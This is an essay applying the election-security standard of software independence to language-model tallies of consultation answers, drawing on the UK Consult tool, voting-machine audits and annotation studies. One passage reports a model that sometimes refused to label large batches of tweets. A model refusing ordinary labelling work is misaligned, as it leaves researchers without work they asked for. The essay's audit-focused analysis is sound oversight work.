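# Software independence as a standard for language-model counts of public opinion

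## How language models count public opinion, and how elections met the same problem

Governments and companies often ask the public questions and let people answer in their own words. Someone then has to work out from thousands of answers how many people were in favour, how many were against, and which reasons came up most. For a long time, teams of people did this by reading every answer and sorting it using a list of categories. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of the reading and sorting, and an organisation could use the same method to decide what values an AI system should follow.

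Counting software can miscount because of a bug, a badly worded instruction or deliberate tampering. American election officials faced this problem in the early 2000s with touchscreen voting machines that kept no paper record. The standard that resulted, software independence, requires roughly that an undetected error in the software cannot cause an undetectable error in the result. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to apply this standard to a language model's count. Election researchers have written a great deal about voting machines, and the builders of language-model tools have written about labelling, but any connection between the two is inferred for now.

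### The stages of a count

The British government uses a tool called Consult to sort responses to public consultations, in which a department sets out a proposal and invites anyone to comment. The Incubator for AI, a team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built Consult and has published its code as well as a description, which makes it a convenient case. Departments run around 500 consultations a year. According to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, analysing one by hand can take months and cost up to £100,000.

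DSIT's *Consult*, a transparency record from May 2025, divides the job into six tasks. Each task is a written instruction, or prompt, to a language model, which was then OpenAI's GPT-4o.

1. Question expansion: the model rewrites the consultation question with background from the proposal, so that the question makes sense standing alone.
2. Agreement: the model labels each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
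3. Theme generation: the software groups the answers into batches by their agreement labels, and the model lists the themes in each batch.
4. Condensation: the model merges the lists from all the batches into one much shorter list, without duplicates.
5. Refinement: the model rewords the themes so that none of them takes a side.
6. Mapping: the model goes back to each answer and assigns it to none, one or several of the final themes, with a reason for the choice.

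DSIT gives the example of a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, where one theme might be "freedom of choice". A response saying that parents, not ministers, should decide what children eat would probably come under that theme. So might a response that wanted the adverts removed because they undermine free choice. The theme is neutral by design, and only the agreement label distinguishes the two responses.

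Errors can pass from one step to the next. If the model wrongly labels an opponent's answer as agreeing, that answer also goes into the wrong batch, where it can affect which themes the model finds. DSIT holds that none of this is a decision, because Consult gives a first look at the answers to officials, who can edit any of its outputs and still have to write the report.

The Department for Transport has a separate tool that works in much the same way. Several language models together extract the main themes, plus some rare ones that the department calls "golden insights". People validate the list, and several models then identify which of the validated themes each answer mentions.

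### Consult since May 2025

Since DSIT wrote its May 2025 record, the tool has gained a stage in which people approve the list of themes before the model uses it. In the record, users could change themes, but no stage was set aside for this. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which covers a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits, describes a sign-off stage between generation and mapping, in which the policy team reviews a long list of generated themes and adds, edits or removes them. In its evaluation of a Scottish consultation, the Incubator for AI (2026) called this step "a new development".

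Sign-off matters because an opinion that no theme covers is left out of the count, however well the model maps responses to themes. In the benefits consultation, human reviewers could choose "none of the above", which the model could not, and they did so for 4.5% of responses.

The main program no longer seems to include the agreement step. Consult's engine is an open-source package called ThemeFinder, and the Incubator for AI's *API reference* prints the source code of the function that runs the whole sequence. As of March 2026, that function generated themes, condensed them, refined them, mapped the answers and then flagged those that contained detailed evidence, but it had no step for labelling an answer as agreeing or disagreeing. In May 2026 the package's download page, the Incubator for AI's *ThemeFinder*, still listed sentiment analysis (DSIT's name for the agreement step) as the first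 stage. The code is the better guide to what the software does, and the page was probably out of date. A count of neutral themes cannot by itself show a majority for or against anything, though a department could still run an agreement step separately or take the split from a tick-box question.

The documentation and code also disagree on a smaller point. According to the reference, condensation has no artificial target for the number of themes, but the code printed underneath sets a target of 30 and begins a loop for lists longer than that. Such mismatches are ordinary in software projects, but they make a published description of a counting program weak evidence about a particular count. The model may also differ from one run to another. DSIT named only GPT-4o, while the download page lists compatible models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. The same page advises against using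 the package for critical purposes yet.

Use of Consult has grown nonetheless. DSIT classed it as pre-deployment in May 2025. The UK government now says the tool has been used in 38 live consultations across 10 departments. Its July notice, *Consult* (2026), invites civil servants to join a waiting list ahead of a full rollout in 2027.

One of the larger jobs was a review of the water industry, in which the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. In the benefits consultation, the Incubator for AI found that the median check took 19 seconds. At that pace, experts could check a little over 4,000 responses in 22 hours, so most of the labels went unchecked unless the 22-hour figure leaves out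 a lot of staff time.

### Paperless voting machines

American voters once faced a worse version of this problem. A direct-recording electronic machine, or DRE, is a computer with a touchscreen. The voter touches a name, the program interprets the touch and adds one to a counter in its memory, and the machine prints the totals when the polls close. Appel and Stark, in *Evidence-Based Elections* (2020), find the fatal flaw in the middle step, because nothing guarantees that the number in memory reflects what the voters touched. Fraudulent software could report whatever totals its author chose.

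The printout at the end does not help much, because this paper trail starts only when the program reports totals. Officials can use it to check that they added up the precincts correctly, but not to check the machine. A recount would not help either, because the software under suspicion made the only record of each vote, and printing that record again would give the same numbers.

People had reason to distrust voting machines even without evidence of a plot. Appel and Stark expect between 100 and 1,000 bugs in every million lines of code, a few of which would let an attacker take over the computer, and a voting machine contains many millions of lines. Keeping the machine off the internet does not remove the risk, because officials must load the candidates and contests for each election, typically from a memory card or USB stick that can also carry malware. Most experts had recognised this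 vulnerability by 2004, and by 2020 only a handful of states still used paperless machines.

An optical scanner is also a computer and is just as open to attack. But the voter fills in an oval on paper before the scanner reads it, so people can count the same ballots by hand. Minnesota did this after its 2008 Senate race. Of 2.4 million votes, about 1 in 10,000 was too ambiguous for the state's canvassing board to interpret. The scanners were 99.99% accurate when compared with the hand recount.

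A consultation falls somewhere between the touchscreen and the scanner. The respondents' words exist before the model reads them, as a marked ballot does, and anyone who has the words can read them again. But the public usually gets only a percentage or a ranking of themes, linked to those words only by labels the model produced. If nobody keeps the original answers out of the counting software's reach, or nobody rereads them, the count is in practice no better than a DRE's. Checking the answers is also harder than checking the ballots was in Minnesota, because ovals leave little room for interpretation, whereas two reviewers of the same answers in the benefits consultation chose identical themes only 65% of the time.

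### The three parts of an evidence-based election

Paper ballots are evidence of who won only if someone guards them and later examines them. Appel and Stark use the term "evidence-based election" for a three-part arrangement in which officials find the true winner and give the electorate convincing evidence that they did.

The voting system must be software-independent. It must be designed so that something other than the software, usually a paper ballot marked by the voter, can expose a software error that changed the result. Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017), in *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, compare such a system to a tamper-evident one, because a serious software problem leaves a detectable trace. They also note that software independence rules out relying on the software but does not establish which evidence officials should trust.

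A compliance audit examines that evidence. Auditors check that the records include every valid vote exactly once and no others, and that nobody has added, removed or altered a ballot between voting and the audit. They review eligibility, chain of custody and physical security, and may have to conclude that the paper records are not good enough to establish who won.

A risk-limiting audit uses paper ballots to test the reported result. Auditors read a random sample of ballots by hand and keep going until the sample gives strong evidence for the reported winner or they have counted every ballot. If the reported outcome is wrong, an audit with a 5% risk limit has at least a 95% chance of correcting it. This guarantee covers only who won, so the exact tally can still be off.

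The compliance audit has to come before the sampling. Bernhard and colleagues define the "correct" outcome in a risk-limiting audit as whatever a full hand count of the paper would show, so if a thousand ballots have gone missing, the audit can confirm the wrong winner. Appel and Stark go further and warn that an audit of unreliable paper records could replace a right result with a wrong one.

For a consultation, the obvious counterparts would be the original answers, a check of those answers against a separate list of everything received, and people who re-read a random sample.

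### An invented example: 10,000 answers

In an invented example, 10,000 people answer, in free text, whether an AI system should ever refuse a lawful request on moral grounds. A language model labels 5,200 answers as support (yes, it should sometimes refuse) and 4,800 as oppose (no, never). The organisation that ran the survey has promised to adopt the majority position, so it lets its AI system refuse such requests.

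Support leads by 400, but it takes far fewer than 400 wrong labels to undo that, because every correction takes one answer from support and gives one to oppose. Write *a* for the number of oppose answers that the model wrongly labelled support, and *b* for the number of support answers that it wrongly labelled oppose. Then:

- true support = 5,200 − *a* + *b*
- true oppose = 4,800 + *a* − *b*

Oppose is the real majority whenever *a* − *b* is greater than 200. At exactly 200, the two sides tie at 5,000 each. If the model mislabelled 201 oppose answers as support and made no other mistakes, the true count is 4,999 to 5,001, and the organisation has adopted the minority position. Those 201 answers are about 2% of the total and roughly one in 26 of the support labels.

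Only the surplus of errors in one direction affects the result, so a model's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it chose the right winner. Suppose a model mislabels 15% of the answers on each side, which is close to the rate at which DSIT reported that Consult and a senior adviser disagreed on whether answers were for or against a proposal. About 1,500 of the 10,000 labels are then wrong, but most of the errors cancel out. A reported count of 5,200 supporters would mean about 5,286 true supporters, so the right side wins. If another model mislabels 10% of oppose answers and 5% of support answers, it gets about 92.5% of the labels right. The same reported count would then mean only about 4,941 true supporters, so the more accurate model would produce the wrong winner.

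Errors that favour one side can happen without anyone intending them. Somebody might write, "It should tell me it thinks I'm doing something wrong, and then do it anyway." That answer should count as oppose, but it expresses so much moral concern that a model could easily label it support. A few hundred answers like that would be enough to produce a wrong result, and so might a small change to the prompt or a new version of the model that labels such answers a little differently. In each case the organisation would publish the same 52% to 48%, and a reader with only those two figures could not tell the result from a correct one.

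## What software independence means

Software independence is meant to rule out wrong results that look exactly like correct ones. Ronald Rivest of MIT and John Wack of the National Institute of Standards and Technology introduced the term in July 2006 in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, a draft for the committee that writes America's voting-machine guidelines. They call a voting system software-independent if no "undetected" fault or alteration in the program can lead to an "undetectable" change in the outcome, and software-dependent otherwise.

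"Undetected" describes a software fault that nobody has found, while "undetectable" describes a change in the outcome that no available evidence could reveal. Rivest and Wack assume that software contains faults nobody has found. They require only that a fault which changes the outcome leave evidence that people can check. Officials with a software-independent system can therefore still announce the wrong winner, but the ballots that prove them wrong will still exist.

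Rivest's 2008 journal version, *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, puts "undetected" in brackets because officials may have other ways of dealing with faults they already know about. The definition's meaning is otherwise the same.

### An adversary who writes the software

Rivest tests a voting system with a thought experiment in which an adversary may study the source code and secretly replace any of the software with their own. The system is software-independent if anyone else, such as a voter, technician, auditor or member of the public, could detect a resulting change in the outcome. Otherwise, it is software-dependent.

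The adversary wins easily against a paperless touchscreen machine, but if voters had marked paper ballots, a hand count would expose the adversary. In *Evidence-Based Elections and Software Independence*, a talk at the DEF CON hacker conference, Rivest (2025) said that even a foreign country or one of the candidates could supply the software, as long as somebody audits.

Few elections will face such a powerful attacker. Rivest uses the attacker to represent everything that programmers and testers miss, and he assumes the errors were in the software from the start and passed certification. The test therefore covers honest mistakes, such as a badly worded prompt, as well as sabotage.

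A voting system is not software-independent just because someone could read its code and find the line that moves the votes. If it were, a paperless machine would pass whenever its maker published the source code. Rivest does not count the software as evidence because it is too hard to evaluate. Two transposed characters in a large program can cause wrong results at unpredictable times, and he considers it effectively impossible, on the budgets available, to establish that a program has no bug that could change an outcome. In his 2025 talk he added that software can modify and erase itself, so the code an investigator reads afterwards may not be the code that counted the votes. He would rather people verified the results than the voting system, and he rejects testing, certified versions and duplicate systems as substitutes.

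### What could happen and what does happen

A voting system can meet Rivest's definition of software independence even in an election where nobody checks the results. He imagines a rule that requires no audit when the winner leads by more than 10%. Under that rule, optical scanners are still software-independent in a landslide because the paper ballots are available for review, although he thinks officials should always do some auditing. In *Software Independence Revisited*, Rivest and Virza (2016) borrow Philip Stark and David Wagner's formula that evidence equals auditability plus auditing, of which software independence provides only the auditability.

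Rivest requires only a "sufficiently high probability" of detection, in an ideal setting where voters and poll workers are alert. He counts ballot-marking devices, which are touchscreens that print a completed paper ballot, as software-independent because he assumes that enough voters will read the printout. However, *A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) cites considerable evidence that voters rarely check such printouts and are unlikely to notice changed votes. Rivest suggested that if his assumption turned out to be false, officials might need to educate voters more. Calling the device software-independent still seems too generous, because if hardly anyone would notice its errors, people are relying on its software in practice. The 2006 draft itself warned that software independence "quickly becomes" software dependence when the checks are hard to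 use.

### Weak and strong versions

Suppose an auditor proves that the software produced the wrong winner. In a strongly software-independent system, officials can correct the outcome without running the election again. In a weakly software-independent system they can detect the error but have no means of recovery. (In 2008 Rivest defined the weak version in a way that technically included the strong one, and Rivest and Virza later added that a weak system is one that isn't strong.)

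Rivest and Wack illustrate the difference between strong and weak software independence with a touchscreen machine that also prints a paper record for the voter to check. If the law lets officials use the paper as the official ballot, they can count it and declare the right winner, so the system is strongly software-independent. If they can use the paper only to show that something went wrong, the same machine is only weakly software-independent.

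A similar point applies to the invented survey about AI refusals. An organisation that keeps all 10,000 answers can have people reread them and then announce a new total. If it instead sends each participant the label the model gave their answer and then deletes the answers, participants could still report wrong labels, and enough reports would discredit the result. But nobody could work out the correct total without asking everybody again.

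### Principle 9.1 of the American guidelines

The committee recommended requiring software independence in 2007, but the Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency that certifies voting systems, did not adopt the requirement until 10 February 2021, in version 2.0 of the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines. Under Principle 9.1, as Jamroga and colleagues quote it, "an error or fault in the voting system software or hardware" must not be able to cause "an undetectable change in election results".

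This is slightly broader than the 2006 definition because it includes hardware, and because "election results" could mean the vote totals as well as the winner. Under the detailed requirements in the Election Assistance Commission's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines VVSG 2.0* (2021), auditors must be able to carry out a meaningful audit even if the software or hardware is faulty or malicious. The machine must also not be able to change a paper ballot undetectably after the voter has submitted it, which could happen if a scanner with a built-in printer could print over the area that holds the voter's choices.

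By the end of April 2026, the Election Assistance Commission had certified only two systems to version 2.0, with five more in progress, according to Democracy Docket's *Despite battles over voting, comity reigns at meeting of federal elections panel* (2026). Most machines in use have certificates under older versions, and commission staff put the cost of replacing them all at $2.71 billion. The commission's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* confirms that the older certificates remain valid. Machines with older certificates can still be software-independent, since most of the country already votes on paper. A draft of version 2.1 was still under review in October 2026, according to the manufacturer ES&S's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), so version 2.0 is the current standard.

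### The formal version

Rivest and Wack's sentence leaves several terms open, including what belongs to the system and what it means to detect an error. Jamroga and colleagues replace it with a mathematical definition, which has these parts:

- *P* is the whole voting system, including its hardware, its procedures and the people who run it.
- *S* is the software, or more exactly the part of the system whose correct behaviour nobody should have to rely on. *P*[*S*] is the system running correct software.
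- *P*[*S′*] is an altered version of the system, with different software but the same hardware, people and procedures.
- *v* is the input, which is mainly the votes as the voters expressed them.
- *E* is one run of the election on that input. It has a result, and it leaves evidence.
- *A* is the set of available audits. Each audit *a* examines the evidence from a run and returns T (accept) or F (reject).

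In keeping with the original idea, *S* covers the programs that record and interpret votes, apply the counting rule and report the outcome. It leaves out voter registration software and the auditors' own programs. Jamroga and colleagues trust the auditors' programs because anyone who doubts one can write their own version and compare the results.

The system is software-independent with respect to *A* if *A* contains an audit *a* that satisfies the following condition for every input *v*, every altered version *P*[*S′*] and every run *E′* of that version:

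> result(*E′*) is a result that *P*[*S*] could have produced from *v*, or *a*(*E′*) = F.

Software independence requires that, whatever software the adversary installs, the audit rejects any result that correct software could not have given. Correct software can give more than one result if the rules break ties at random. Jamroga and colleagues start from a weaker formula, which is satisfied if the audit would catch at least one run of each altered version, and then strengthen it to cover every run with a wrong result. They also consider letting auditors use a different audit for each run, but then the auditors may have no way to tell which audit a particular election needs.

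Whether a system is software-independent depends on *A*, and an audit belongs in *A* only if people can carry it out. A test that is illegal, unaffordable or too slow doesn't count. The same machines could therefore be software-independent in a state that allows hand counts but not in one that forbids them. A system can also become software-independent without changing, if somebody invents a new way to examine the evidence. Jamroga and colleagues compare this to the arrival of DNA tests in criminal investigations.

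The audits also depend on what the system records. If an election keeps only its paper ballots, auditors cannot examine the voting machines' hard disks. An audit's verdict is determined by the evidence, so two runs that leave identical evidence must receive the same verdict. If the organisation behind the survey keeps only the totals, a correct count and a wrong one can leave the same record, and any audit that accepts the correct count must also accept the wrong one.

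### An audit that always cries foul

The formal work also exposed a gap in Rivest and Wack's original definition, which requires that wrong outcomes be detectable but sets no requirement for correct ones. An auditor who rejects every result never misses a wrong outcome, so the 2006 definition, read literally, lets any system pass, even a paperless touchscreen machine.

Jamroga and colleagues close an unintended gap in the definition of software independence by adding a condition they call soundness, which requires the audit to accept when the correct software has run as it should. They also want anyone who raises an alarm to provide evidence that lets a third party judge whether the alarm is genuine.

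Jamroga and colleagues hold that a detectable error must leave evidence, whereas Rivest wrote in 2008 that it need not leave tangible proof, as long as someone can notice it and report it. The difference matters when a voter claims that a touchscreen printed the wrong name. The machine may have failed, or the voter may have pressed the wrong button or be lying, and often nobody can tell which. Jamroga and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a losing candidate's supporters could otherwise discredit any election by complaining. Such disputes are easier to settle in a survey if the organisation has kept the original answers, since anyone can compare a disputed label with what the participant wrote.

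### False alarms and missed errors

Most audits check a sample, so they can go wrong by chance. Rivest and Wack had already noted that detection also depends on chance in some cryptographic voting systems. In some of these systems, a voter has at least a 50% chance of catching a misrepresented vote. Someone who alters ten votes, each with an independent 50% chance of discovery, escapes detection less than once in 1,000 attempts.

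Jamroga and colleagues turn this into a contest. A defender chooses an audit plan, and an attacker who knows the plan then chooses how to alter the software. The attacker knows, for example, that auditors will draw a random sample of ballots, but not which ones. Two numbers measure how well the plan does against the worst possible attack:

- ε (epsilon) is the highest probability that the audit rejects a correct outcome, which is a false alarm.
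- δ (delta) is the highest probability that the audit accepts a wrong outcome, which is a missed error.

Jamroga and colleagues call a false alarm a "false negative" and a missed error a "false positive", because they treat acceptance as the positive result. Readers used to medical tests may expect the opposite.

A voting system is (ε₀, δ₀)-software-independent if some available audit plan keeps the false-alarm rate to at most ε₀ and the missed-error rate to at most δ₀, whatever the votes are. The strict version, (0, 0), allows no errors of either kind. The loose version requires only that ε + δ be less than 1.

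The threshold of 1 is the sum of the two error probabilities for an auditor who guesses. Suppose an auditor ignores the evidence and tosses a biased coin, rejecting the outcome whenever it lands heads. If heads has probability *p*, the auditor rejects correct outcomes with probability *p* and accepts wrong ones with probability 1 − *p*, which add up to 1. The auditor who rejects everything is the case where *p* = 1. To be loosely software-independent, a system has to allow an audit for which the sum is less than 1. This is a weak requirement, because an audit with no false alarms that misses 99% of wrong outcomes would meet it.

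A risk-limiting audit gives a much stronger guarantee. If the paper ballots and the eligibility checks are trustworthy, the system is (0, α)-software-independent, where α (alpha) is the audit's risk limit, the maximum chance that the audit misses a wrong outcome.

The zero chance of a false alarm is less obvious, since an unlucky sample can make a correct outcome look doubtful. When that happens, the auditors keep counting instead of rejecting the outcome, and at worst a full count of trustworthy paper confirms it. Bad luck therefore lengthens the audit but never produces a false alarm. If officials always counted every ballot by hand, they would never miss an error either, and the system would be strictly software-independent.

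Both numbers depend on the full count being correct. A consultation could not simply claim the zero, because two people may interpret the same written answer differently.

### An audit that checks one ballot

Jamroga and colleagues also describe a deliberately weak audit. Voters fill in paper ballots, a scanner reads them, and officials publish every scan with a link to the matching ballot. The auditors first check that there are as many scans as ballots. They then count the votes on the scans and compare their result with the announced one. Finally, they draw one paper ballot at random and compare it with its scan. They reject the outcome if any of these checks fails.

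Dishonest software could publish altered scans that agree with its false totals, and the first two checks would still pass. Only the last check uses the paper ballots. Any ballot might be the one drawn, so the auditors could in principle catch any alteration, which is enough to meet Rivest and Wack's definition. But their chance of catching it is only the fraction of scans that were altered.

The survey could have the same audit if the organisation published the model's label for every answer. The 10,000 labels would add up to the announced 5,200 and 4,800. An auditor would then draw one answer at random, read it and compare it with its label. If 201 wrong labels had reversed the majority, the auditor would have a 2.01% chance of drawing one of them, so the audit would accept the wrong result 97.99% of the time.

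The audit can also reject correct results. Suppose that support leads by 5,200 to 4,800, and that faulty software swaps the labels of 4,800 answers on each side. The totals and the winner are still right, but 96% of the labels are wrong, so the audit has a 96% chance of rejecting the outcome. To make the wrong side win with the same answers, an attacker would need to change only 201 support labels to oppose, and would again go undetected 97.99% of the time. The audit's worst-case rates of rejecting a correct outcome and accepting a wrong one therefore add up to at least 1.94. By Jamroga and colleagues' definitions, this audit is worse than tossing a coin, and a system with no better audit available is not even loosely software-independent.

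Reading more answers solves only part of the problem. With 150 random draws, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 201 wrong labels. But if a single mismatch rejects the result, a model that makes a few harmless errors on each side would nearly always fail too. A useful audit has to test whether the errors are large and lopsided enough to change the winner.

### A trusted person who counts in private

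End-to-end verifiability is a stricter standard that people sometimes confuse with software independence. In an end-to-end verifiable election, each voter can check that the system recorded their vote as they intended and included it among the votes collected, and anyone can check the count. Most such systems publish encrypted votes, so people can make these checks without learning how anyone else voted.

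Jamroga and colleagues separate the two ideas with a toy example. Voters fill in paper ballots, run them through a scanner and drop them into a box. A trusted person appointed by the election authority takes the box away and counts the ballots in private. The scanner's software sends its own result to this person, who announces the result if the two counts agree and raises an alarm if they differ.

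This system is software-independent. If altered software changes the result, the trusted person will notice that it doesn't match the private count. But the system is not end-to-end verifiable. Voters cannot check that their ballots were included in the count, and observers cannot check the count, so the trusted person could announce an invented result without anyone knowing.

Software independence permits this because it covers only problems in the software and assumes that the rest of the system, including the trusted person, works as it should. It also does not specify who must be able to detect an error. End-to-end verifiability also accounts for the possibility that officials are dishonest, in line with Bernhard and colleagues' view that people with a stake in a significant election cannot necessarily trust the people or equipment running it. If voters and observers can catch every wrong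 result, they can catch those caused by software, so a system that is end-to-end verifiable in this full sense is also software-independent.

A government department could meet the weaker standard in much the same way. One official could read and tally every response to a consultation in private, then compare the total with the language model's. The published count would no longer depend on the model, but the public would have to trust the official.

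## What counts as software, outcome and detection when a language model counts

In a voting machine, the software is the program that interprets marks and adds them up, and the outcome is usually the name of the winner. Both are harder to define for a language-model count, which may not have a winner. Its result depends on a program, but also on the wording of the prompt, which answers the model received together and sometimes which categories the model created during the count.

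### What belongs inside the software boundary

Jamroga and colleagues count as software any part of a system that nobody should have to rely on, which may include more than computer code. Even a paragraph of English therefore counts as software if people shouldn't have to trust it to believe the result. Auditors need something to compare the software's output with, so three things must not be counted as software: the source record (the answers as participants submitted them, fixed before any model reads them), the rule for counting the answers, and the people who do the checking.

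The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, clearly count as software. Nobody can read them and work out how the model will label an answer. Whatever the provider does to the model also counts. Many organisations use a model by sending text to an endpoint, which is an address on the provider's servers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that providers update the weights, safety policies and serving equipment without changing the endpoint, and that routing errors have affected up to 16% of requests. A department could send 10,000 answers to one endpoint over several days and have two different models label them.

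Nobody knows exactly how often providers update models without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 endpoints over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. The researchers had no independent record of real changes, so some of these may be mistakes. All but three of the suspected changes involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and which customers might expect to stay the same. An organisation can avoid unannounced updates by running a downloaded model on its own computers, but the weights still count as software, because a model that never changes can mislabel the same answers every time.

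A prompt counts as software, though it is harder to classify because it resembles the instructions that officials give to people counting ballots. It states what the labels mean and is also meant to get a particular model to apply them. The organisation should define the labels separately, in a written rule that a person could follow without the model. The prompt is then one attempt to make the model follow that rule, and it counts as software because the attempt may fail. If the prompt is the only statement of the rule, nobody can show that a label is wrong, since "support" just means whatever the model labels as support.

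How researchers present answers to the model also matters. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions the same but varied the task in ways any researcher might, such as asking for the two labels together or separately, or sending the tweets one at a time or in groups of six. The share of tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and setup. Sending tweets in groups of six lowered the share labelled offensive by an average of 5.9 percentage points. It also raised the hate-speech share for three models and lowered it for the other four, so no single adjustment could correct for the effect of grouping.

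Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, are less concerned about batching. They tested eight models on tweets that people had already labelled, with up to 1,000 tweets in a prompt. Six of the models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy with batches of up to 100, so Pipal and colleagues consider batches of 25 to 100 safe for most models. Two OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points with the largest batches. A loss of less than two points is probably acceptable for research on broad patterns, but a close vote needs more accuracy. If the errors all favoured one side, a two-point loss could turn a true tie into a reported 52% to 48%.

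Several models in the same tests sorted tweets by topic more accurately in larger batches. Pipal and colleagues suggest that the other tweets may have helped the model distinguish the categories. If so, an answer's label depends partly on which other answers are in the same batch, and the order of submissions is also part of the software.

### Filters and interviewers

Before the count, a pipeline may throw out answers that look like spam or have nothing to do with the question. This resembles checking who is eligible to vote, and Jamroga and colleagues leave eligibility software outside the boundary. Rivest is stricter about a similar case, the electronic poll books that some polling places use to record who has turned up. He regards a poll book as software-dependent if it makes no paper record of each voter, because nobody can then check that the number of ballots matches the number of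 voters.

A filter should get the stricter treatment, because it selects answers by their content and can therefore favour one side. In the invented survey, suppose that a filter discards 401 valid oppose answers and the model then correctly labels the rest, finding 5,200 in support and 4,800 opposed. The true count is 5,200 in support and 5,201 opposed. Filters may also be less steady than other steps. When Pipal and colleagues increased the batch size to 1,000, most models lost 5 to 9 points of accuracy at deciding whether a tweet was relevant, the task on which batching generally did the most harm.

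The standard does not cover software that influences what people say. Rivest's example is a touchscreen that shows one candidate's name in slightly brighter letters. The screen may be unfair, but there is no correct outcome for it to change until the voter has made a choice. Similarly, a chatbot that interviews participants or helps them write their answers could nudge thousands of people in the same direction, and a software-independent pipeline would still count the nudged answers correctly.

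### Four kinds of result

The organisation behind the invented survey could publish any of these:

- **A majority:** 52% of participants think that the AI system should sometimes refuse a lawful request.
- **Theme counts:** the number of answers that mention each theme in a codebook (the written categories and rules for sorting answers) that people settled before the count.
- **Invented themes:** a list of themes that the model itself found in the answers.
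- **A summary:** a page or two of prose about what participants said.

The standard applies fully to the question of which side has the majority. The organisation can write down the question and the counting rule in advance, and the outcome can only be support, oppose or a tie. Anyone with the source record can reread the answers and work out which outcome is right, although readers will disagree about some answers.

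Software independence applies to theme counts if people can apply the codebook without the model and the organisation says exactly what it is claiming. The claim must be specific because theme counts have no winner, and an exact count of thousands of free-text answers will almost never be perfect. An auditor could show the falsity of claims such as "more answers mentioned privacy than any other theme" or "between 20% and 25% of answers mentioned privacy". Given such a claim, software independence covers whether the counts are right under that codebook, but it doesn't establish that the codebook was good.

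The software can also make many errors when the codebook is fixed. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) had eight models sort 13,166 short passages from 668 workplace interviews, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. When one model applied the same codebook three times, its average agreement with itself was between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model. Agreement between different models was only about 0.69. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three models gave identical sets of categories to between 38% and 82% of responses, depending on the question. Identical sets were rarest where responses touched on several categories, since a disagreement about one minor category prevents a match. A claim about one theme is therefore easier to defend than a claim that every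 answer has exactly the right set of labels.

Themes that the model invented are a harder case, because no single list of themes is correct for a given set of answers. Tamme and colleagues gave eight models the same sample of interviews and the same instructions for writing a codebook. GPT-4.1 produced an average of 15 categories and DeepSeek v4-pro produced 25. On workload, GPT-4.1 had three categories and Claude Opus 4.8 had five, including separate ones for working hours and for stress. Each model wrote only one codebook per subject, so some of the difference may be luck, but an organisation that runs its pipeline once has as much of a problem if the difference is luck as if it is systematic.

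The choice of categories can change which theme ranks first, even when every label is correct. Suppose 2,400 survey answers mention trust and 1,800 mention freedom. A model that treats trust as one theme will rank it first. Another model might split it into trust in the company, with 1,300 answers, and trust in the AI system, with 1,100, which would put freedom first. A codebook written by a model is therefore software until people have read enough of the answers to judge it and have adopted it. After that, the organisation can count answers with it as with any other fixed codebook. It can also make claims about the list of themes itself, for example that no missing theme appears in more than 5% of answers, which an auditor could test by reading a sample.

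A prose summary can meet the standard only where someone can restate its claims as statements that are true or false. For example, a reader can check "Most of those who supported refusal mentioned weapons" against the source record. But if the summary says "Participants took a thoughtful and cautious view", people could read every answer and still have no agreed way to show that it was wrong.

A summary can also mislead by leaving things out, even when every sentence in it is true, and there is no list of acceptable summaries to compare it with. Summaries probably vary more between runs where they explain than where they describe. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model answered the same 44 questions about one research paper eight times. The average similarity between its answers was 0.664, where identical texts score 1, but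 0.750 for questions about the paper's data and sources. An organisation publishing a summary could attach a short list of checkable claims and have people audit those.

### What counts as detecting an error

Someone detects a wrong count by comparing the labels with the source record under the written rule. Other signs of trouble may help find bugs, but they come from the software under suspicion. For example, the reasons Consult's model generates for its choice of themes can sound plausible even when a label is wrong. Confidence scores have the same weakness. Reiter and colleagues found that the scores predicted whether a model would repeat its label better than they predicted whether people would agree with it. Confidence in the offensive-language labels also fell by an average of 6.6 points when the same tweets were submitted in groups of six.

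Missing labels are easy to overlook. In the interviews that Tamme and colleagues studied, models left between a quarter and two fifths of the passages without any category. Sometimes the model had found no category that applied and sometimes it had failed to return a result, but both appeared as the same blank in the records. Pipal and colleagues had to add an instruction for one small OpenAI model because it sometimes refused to label large batches. If a pipeline turns such failures into "no theme", the published label table will look complete. An auditor who has the original answers can still find the error by reading some of those left without a theme.

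### When repeated runs disagree

Some voting rules leave part of the result to chance. Rivest doesn't object to software that breaks ties in different ways, as long as every result it could give is legally acceptable for the votes cast. Jamroga and colleagues call such results admissible. A language model can also give different results from the same answers, but they aren't all admissible. In a tie, the voting rule allows either side to win. When two runs label the same answer differently, the labelling rule usually allows only one of the labels, so the other is an error. An organisation could declare that whatever label the model returns is correct, but then every result would be admissible and no result could fail an audit.

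Some answers are ambiguous. Suppose that careful readers find 4,950 answers that clearly support refusal, 4,750 that clearly oppose it and 300 that they could fairly put on either side. Support wins if it gets at least 51 of the 300, and oppose wins if support gets fewer than 50, so both results are admissible. Now suppose that faulty software gives all 300 to support every time. Oppose can then never win, but an auditor has no grounds to reject any of the runs, because each one produces an admissible result.

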